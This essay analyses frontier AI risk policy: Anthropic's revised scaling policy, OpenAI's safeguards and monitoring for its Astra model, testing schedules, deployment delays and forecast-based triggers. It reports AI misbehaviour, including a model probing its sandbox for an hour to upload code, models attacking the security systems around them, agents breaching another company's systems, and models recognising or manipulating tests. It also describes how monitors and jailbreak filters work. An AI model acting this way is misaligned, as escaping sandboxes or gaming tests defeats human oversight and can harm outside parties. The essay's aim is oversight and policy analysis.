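Once the filters exist, Anthropic can repair them quickly. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company can have a model write many variants of it and train a filter to block them.

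Securing the weights took more than 100 new controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, copying them would take under three hours at 100 megabytes a second but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second.

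The scope of these controls excluded attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, the company also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should prevent even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The narrower standard may have been sensible. But Anthropic met its deadline partly by lowering its security requirements, and settling the question a week before launch made the change look like an excuse.

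### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI had also prepared early for the High level, one below Critical. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High for biology, and in July it released one that it rated High. It gave a similar warning about hacking that December. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on one set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach High.

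| Date | OpenAI's steps on hacking |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Releases the first model it treats as High |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | Still has many Astra jobs paused and its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

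The August finding took only a few days of testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

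OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks for a different reason: a security incident in which its AI agents, though not Astra, compromised another company's systems during a test. The incident and the finding came close together, so it is hard to say how quickly OpenAI would have acted on the finding alone. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

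OpenAI previously monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

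An hour is short compared with the roughly 43 hours Astra typically needed to take over the British government's hardest test network, but a faster model would leave less time to intervene. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computation as the work it checks, so a company has to keep paying for it after the engineers have finished their work.

For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but at the new rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, looks for patterns across a user's conversations, and limits the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first, with plans to give defenders wider access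 later. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI could move this fast because it had improved its hacking safeguards with each release since February. It also gained time by slowing its training. But OpenAI itself decided the safeguards were good enough, and announced this while it was still running a new round of attacks on them.

### Protection against states

RAND, a research institute, has proposed five levels of security for model weights. Level 5, the highest, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cites Level 5 as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to build alone.

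Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, people generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed theft. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

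The delay clause can cover a few weeks, as it did at OpenAI, but a company with competitors close behind is much less likely to honour it for years.

### Evidence that a model is safe to rely on

A developer also needs evidence that a model won't cause harm of its own accord. OpenAI set up hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

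That result is encouraging, but a clean record rules out only fairly common failures. If a model shows no bad behaviour in 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Among 10,000 agents in the same situation, that could mean 300 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Computers can run that many tests, but running more doesn't help if the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic acknowledges that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that AI could eventually do much of the research behind the safety assessments, in which case a deceptive model might tamper with the evidence about itself.

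Karnofsky expects some important risks to appear only in very advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand. AI might speed up the research enough to solve the problem, or developers might have to rely on an educated guess. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate *S* for this safeguard or calculate the margin it needs.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until February 2026, still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

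The promise already had an exception, which Williams and Freund of the research centre GovAI trace to the first version. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Karnofsky began pushing for a new approach in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that the threshold for automating entry-level research was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general promise to pause.

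It gave three main reasons. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so their results never gave outsiders the clear warning Anthropic had hoped for. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Third, some of the future safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards weakly enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

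Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But when a company can't put a safeguard in place, the people judging its test results have a reason to decide that the safeguard isn't needed yet.

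Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
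| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security at about RAND's level 4 |
| Models with the access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Publish their abilities, their tendencies and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that they won't sabotage in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely |
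| Automating or greatly accelerating research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess models' behaviour and get an outside review | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Many of the plans in the last row come from the new Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on the Roadmap, but the goals are not hard commitments. The firmest promise is to keep the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already had. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also replaced its general promise to delay with the two conditional ones.

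Anthropic's old policy would have required the company, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, to explain how it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. Williams and Freund point out that the company no longer promises to do this, though its regular risk reports may include some of the same information.

Anthropic also removed hacking, which it had listed as an ability under active assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have concluded that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after the removal, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of the model's hacking ability.

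### Whether the promise gave way

Critics had accused Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments even before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared in May 2025, as news leaked that Claude Opus 4 would need ASL-3 protections. The criticism became much sharper after version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and treats the change as a matter of trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalls that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

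Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had called it empty in advance.

Karnofsky replies that the revision corrects a design mistake. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak protections turned out to be. If a goal is out of reach, staff either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline won't arrive. He compares this to a runner who gets a better time when aiming for a personal best than when aiming for a world record. He expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to keep people working on the Roadmap, but admits that these pressures might be weaker than the threat of a pause.

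Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind; keep it but use the exception, which would give the company a reason to play down how much risk its own models added; or drop it and explain why, which they prefer. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a report will attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

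The critics are right that Anthropic backed away from its promise as the thresholds came closer. Karnofsky himself says that Anthropic might have reached the next thresholds within two years, that the safeguards would not have been ready by then, and that he wanted to change the policy before the last possible moment. His better argument is that Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway, and that admitting this early shows governments that they cannot leave the problem to companies.

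Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks, citing its framework. It is debatable whether that was significant, but it is more than a sceptic would have expected from a voluntary document. It also fits his view of achievable goals, because OpenAI could see how to finish the work.

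### Releasing safeguards early and improving them

More than a year before the revision, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had answered the complaint that risk management is too slow for AI. Mature industries such as nuclear power have detailed methods for estimating risk, but AI might take decades to develop them. He proposed that companies treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it often. Critics should therefore worry less about how rigorous a framework is and more about how often the company revises it. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

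Releasing a safeguard and then improving it works well for misuse filters. Anthropic launched its filters knowing they were imperfect, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and could fix weaknesses within weeks. Someone might cause harm in the meantime, but each failure the company notices helps it improve the next version.

Policies have proved harder to improve quickly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took a year to produce, in what Karnofsky calls a "very long and effortful process", partly because people treated any loosening as dishonourable. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite every few weeks. Laws take even longer to change, because each amendment can start a new political fight.

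The approach is least suited to protecting weights from states, because a company can't recover a stolen copy by improving its security afterwards. The security work has to start long before it is needed. If it takes two years and models could need it by February 2028, as Anthropic's leaders thought possible, the company had to begin by February 2026. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had launched its ambitious security projects, but their results are still uncertain.

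## Testing throughout development and use

Testing more often is much easier for a developer than building safeguards faster. The first proposed fix is therefore to replace the single test before release with measurements that start during training and continue for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Why internal use comes first

By the time a company tests a model for release, its staff have usually been working with it for weeks. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare those available to employees each day with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the average gap was about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

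METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for earlier tests for dangerous abilities, because a model can do harm before its release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, advises companies to extend their frameworks to internal use. It also advises them to test, before that use begins, whether the model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

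In July 2026 OpenAI described a problem that its earlier tests had missed but internal use revealed. One of its models, built to work alone for long periods, tried to upload code to GitHub from a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and uploaded the code. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

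If a test leads a company to delay only a model's public release, its staff can keep using the model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays, citing Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. The longer the delay, the further internal models can advance beyond those that outsiders can study.

### Cheap tests on each checkpoint

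Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. They can run a quick automated test on each checkpoint, and add human experts, better scaffolding and larger token budgets only when the score changes.

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every week and tests it on 400 hacking tasks, drawn afresh from a large pool. A model that succeeds half the time will usually score between about 45% and 55%, varying by chance. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the company might call for fuller tests when the score rises by 7 points.

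A developer should measure the rise in test scores from the last checkpoint that went through the fuller tests. If scores rise by 3 points a week, comparing each checkpoint with the previous week's would never show a 7-point rise, but comparing it with the last fully tested checkpoint would show a 9-point rise in the third week.

Each weekly test costs $4,000 if it uses a million tokens per task at $10 per million tokens. It would cost $200,000, or more than $10 million a year, if it used 50 million tokens per task, as the UK AI Security Institute has for hacking tasks. Companies can run their own models for less than the public price, but they still have to take chips away from other work.

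Testing early checkpoints may also reveal things that the finished model hides. If a model learns to conceal an unwanted goal during training, it was probably worse at concealing it halfway through.

### Monitoring real work and reopening safety arguments

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring a person to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this isn't enough for a model that works alone for days, because the purpose of a long series of actions may not be visible in any one of them. OpenAI's newer monitoring therefore covers the whole sequence.

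Anthropic has a similar plan, called "eyes on everything", for its own research. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude.

Such logs can also show when a company's case for a model's safety no longer holds. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make:

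1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to during internal use.
4. The developer would notice if the model's reasoning turned subversive.

A single logged attempt would disprove the third claim and require the company to reassess the argument, whatever the latest test scores were. A new training method that made the model's written reasoning harder to follow would weaken the fourth claim, even if the model behaved perfectly. This improves on a fixed schedule because the company knows which claim to re-examine and can do so without waiting for the next round of tests.

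### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't check most of these claims from a finished model. They need to see the training process and the logs of internal use, but until recently they often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. For GPT-5.5, outside testing lasted eight days.

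Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It gives three reasons:

- Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. A misaligned model might, for instance, try to corrupt the training of its successor.
- Risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alert.
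- Models may recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo also points to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. But METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic support the conclusion, since the unreleased models made the speed-up easier to see.

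In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to this kind of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that evaluators have begun work and that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. The arrangement is weak because evaluators depend on the company for access. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and dropped one planned check partway through. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could make it harder for a company to send them away.

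### What current rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring continuous testing. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They must state in their frameworks what triggers these tests and justify the choice. The Code suggests six kinds of trigger: time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and permissions a model has).

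Under the last two, a company could promise a new test whenever it raises a model's token limit or connects it to the web.

The company has to investigate more broadly or deeply if the light tests, an incident or monitoring after release gives cause for concern. It also has to carry out a full assessment, at least before it puts the model on the market and again under certain other conditions. This means identifying and analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process.

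The Code doesn't specify how far apart the triggers can be. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes wording that suggested a milestone at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, but the final text has no such figure.

Internal use is harder to regulate. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only external deployment. Others exempt research and development without clearly distinguishing it from ordinary internal use. For example, using a model to write its successor's training code is both research and internal use.

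California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's internal models have been about two months ahead of its public ones, so a summary could easily reach the state after the model it covers has been released to the public.

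The law also leaves the quality of the assessment to the company. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has decided that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the internal models covered include any that do large-scale research with full autonomy.

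Suppose Anthropic publishes a report 30 days after the date it covers, and staff start using a much more capable model the day after the covered date. If the next report is published six months after the first, it will appear about seven months after staff began using the model. The policy also provides for a faster analysis, within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow decision delays publication however long staff have been using the model.

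### A fixed wait before internal use

None of these rules guarantees testers any time before a company starts using its own model. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a simple way to provide it. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. This short fingerprint of the exact weights changes if any weight does, so the auditor could later confirm which model the staff are using without holding a copy. For the next *X* days, the company could only test the checkpoint for safety and continue training it. Lawmakers would start *X* at 10 days and might raise it to 90.

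The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute floor would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, which annawang does not specify. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained another that could counter it. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke that permission.

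The proposal allows training to continue during the wait because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each filing stopped training. A pause would also build up an overhang, a stock of unused algorithmic improvements that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

Because training continues, the waits overlap. If a company files a checkpoint every ten days and *X* is 30, its staff still get a new model every ten days, but each is 30 days old. At 29 points a year, that puts them about 2.4 points of capability behind, and a 60-day wait puts them 4.8 behind. Brinton's alternative, to let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, would at first put them about as far behind, since the gap he measured was 5 points. It needs no auditor, but it would give companies a reason to rush their public releases.

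Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. On those figures, the wait is more useful for giving testers time than for slowing progress.

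Fourteen days is probably too short even for testing. Under the European code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, miclchen notes. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its preliminary finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A 60-day wait would cover either, with about a month left over.

The proposal has other problems:

- **Training and safety testing can both be dangerous.** OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which the rule would have allowed from the first day.
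- **A hash identifies only the weights.** New scaffolding or a larger token budget can make the same weights much more capable after the wait has ended.
- **Somebody has to judge what "substantially more capable" means.** The developer does so first, probably using the cheap tests.
- **The wait postpones the kind of use that reveals some faults.** OpenAI discovered its model's persistence by putting it to work.

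A fixed deployment lag also ends on schedule, whatever the tests find. If testers find a serious fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait, staff can still start using the model two days later unless another rule forbids it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish such a lag from a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. A freeze doesn't expire, but it works only if someone measures capability correctly, so it has the same difficulties as a capability threshold.

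### Where more testing stops helping

Quick tests stop being useful as warnings once models pass them. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, and a rule triggered by a 7-point rise in the score can't work when the score is 96%. The company then has to write harder tests or run slow ones on a fixed schedule.

Testing more often also leaves less time to test carefully. Under its original three-month schedule, Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's full abilities. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Inference Magazine argues that thorough elicitation now takes substantial time and computation, so this problem is likely to get worse.

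Testers can't always find slow-appearing faults sooner by running more copies of an agent. If a fault occurs at random about once in every 1,000 days of an agent's work, testers who run 1,000 copies for ten days should see it about ten times. But if it occurs only after an agent has spent 20 days on the same project, those ten-day tests will miss it. annawang expects more faults of this kind as models gain memory, take on longer tasks and work in large groups, so *X* may have to grow.

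Somebody also has to act on the results. The European code deals with this partly by making companies set their risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this prevents them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. S.B. 53 mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policies. That is sensible when lawmakers know little, but it won't stop a company that reports a danger and carries on.

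Even perfect continuous testing would remove only one of the delays, *T*. The safety margin would still have to cover *g*(*E* + *S*) + *u*. The table uses the same developer as before, with capability doubling every four months and *u* at zero.

| | Margin with tests every six months | Margin with continuous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues after the warning | 27-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Development halts at the warning | 3.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

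Continuous testing cuts the margin by a factor of 2.8 (1.5 doublings) in both rows. A developer that relied on cheap tests alone could easily lose more than this gain through poor elicitation. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a small token budget led to capability being underestimated by 2.8 doublings. Adding that to *u* would raise the 9.5-fold margin to about 66-fold, far more than the developer needed with thorough tests every six months. Cheap tests therefore have to trigger thorough ones and can't replace them.

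A developer willing to halt gains the most from testing throughout development and use, because it can let models get very close to the threshold before stopping. A developer that continues still needs thirteen months after the earliest possible warning to decide and build. It can shorten that time only by starting to build before any test gives a warning.

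## Triggers based on forecasts

A company that expects a dangerous ability within a year can start building safeguards while its models still fail every test for that ability. Under a forecast trigger, the company promises to start whenever the ability is likely to arrive before the safeguards could be ready.

### The rule

Let *A* be the number of months until a developer first has a model above the capability threshold, and *S* the number of months it needs to build the safeguards. The developer starts building as soon as

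P(*A* ≤ *S*) ≥ *q*

where *q* is the risk of being late that it is willing to accept.

Suppose forecasters think *A* follows a normal distribution with a median of 18 months and a standard deviation of 8, and the safeguards take 12 months. Twelve months is 0.75 standard deviations below the median, so the probability that *A* is less than 12 months is about 23%. If *q* is 10%, the developer should already have started. The 10% point is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the developer should have started when the median was about 22 months away (12 + 1.28 × 8).

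A developer that starts exactly on time still has a 10% chance of needing the delay clause. If it has four thresholds, each with separate safeguards and an independent 10% risk, the chance of needing the clause at least once is 34%.

A less certain forecast calls for an earlier start. If the standard deviation is 16 months instead of 8, the developer should start when the median is almost 33 months away. The building time is also uncertain. If its standard deviation is 6 months and the forecast's is still 8, the combined standard deviation is 10, and the developer should start when the median is about 25 months away instead of 22. A developer that reviews its forecast only every six months should also look six months further ahead. In the example, it would use the probability for the next 18 months, which is 50%.

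### Where the probability could come from

The simplest method is to extend a benchmark trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 12 hours. If the danger begins at 160 hours, that model was 3.7 doublings short. Models would reach 160 hours in about 26 months if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or in about 15 months if it doubled every four.

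Uncertainty about the starting point matters just as much. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if everyone knew the doubling time was four months, the crossing could be anywhere from 5 to 20 months away. METR (2026) says its error bars used to be about a factor of two in each direction but have widened as fewer tasks remain that models fail.

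Forecasters also have to decide which tasks matter. Naam calculated a 33-fold gap between task lengths on benchmarks and those inside OpenAI, and he finds that it is growing. That gap is five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate, so two people could agree on the trend and still disagree by that much about when models will be dangerous in practice.

A model's result on a benchmark that hasn't been run yet can sometimes be estimated from its results on others. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared general capability scores with time horizons for 14 reasoning models, and on 7 April predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's result was at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is consistent with the prediction, but METR's tasks were too short to show whether the true figure was much higher.

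A developer can also predict its next model's performance from smaller models, using methods like those from van Adrichem's and Patel's teams. These methods give the expected score for a training run of a given size, and the company's schedule shows when that run is planned. Outsiders rarely know the schedule, and even the company may not have planned training runs as far ahead as it needs to prepare its safeguards.

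If an ability has no good benchmark, a company can ask people to forecast it. Hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only a few questions of general interest (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). AI forecasters may solve both problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance.

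A company could ask such bots for a new estimate every week. But their record comes from ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and Alexander says researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds. He singles out conditional forecasts, which safety teams often need, for example to judge whether a model would cross the threshold if the company trained it.

### METR's six-month outlooks

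METR has come closest to using a forecast trigger. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing the risk from "near-future models" as well as from GPT-5 itself. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated how capable the company's models could become over the following six months.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was on trend. It then resampled its past results many times, each time getting a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible current horizon. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models before the release. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as its worst case, which reached 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed most other ways of extending the trend would stay below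 20 hours.

METR then considered a model with a 20-hour horizon, which would still fail at least half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Agents also did worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, and some that could solve hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore thought it unlikely that OpenAI's models would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast within six months, or that the models could get and defend the resources they needed to survive outside human control.

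METR's choices correspond to an *S* of six months and a *q* of 2.5% in the formula. The *q* is cautious, but six months is too short for a developer that needs twelve to put safeguards in place. If the worst case had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 38 hours by October, nearly twice the level METR had argued was safe.

METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify, including one that the model's abilities matched the trend in effective training compute.

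The projection appears to have held for OpenAI. Metavert gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of about 5.9 hours in early 2026, well below the worst case. The check is incomplete because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed GPT-5.5 as unmeasured in May. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed the 13-hour line in April. METR had made no projection for Anthropic, so its projection didn't fail, but a government or rival company that applied the figure to the whole industry would have been wrong.

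The conclusion about danger is harder to score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Starting one is much easier than surviving outside the company, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the November forecast. METR had deliberately left most kinds of sabotage inside companies out of the November assessment, and a trigger based on a forecast can warn only of the dangers that the forecasters chose to cover.

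METR (2025) has since planned regular assessments of whole companies, again based partly on extrapolation. These assessments should help with one weakness of the earlier reports, which appeared only when a company released a model and asked for an evaluation.

### The forecasting duty in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make forecasts too. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says that for each risk with defined tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can use surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

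This clause doesn't set a probability at which the company must start work. The framework must separately describe the safeguards each tier needs, but the forecasting clause doesn't require an estimate of how long they will take to build (*S*). If a company expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 24 months and the safeguards take 18 months to build, it may already be late, and a regulator who sees only the dates won't know. Requiring companies to report *S* beside each date would let the regulator see this risk and would take almost no extra work.

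The code also says that the EU's AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This is sensible, because a company that feared punishment for every wrong date would give ranges too wide to be useful. But somebody at the AI Office has to notice when the estimates are repeatedly wrong in the same direction. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit.

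### How past forecasts have turned out

Most forecasts of recent AI progress were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Researchers came closer but still underestimated it.

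Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. By February 2026 they found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The table includes one of their incorrect predictions, for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software.

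| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
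| Most of the forecasting panel that Todd joined | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Models reached it in April 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours for a model released in February |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI is making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 |

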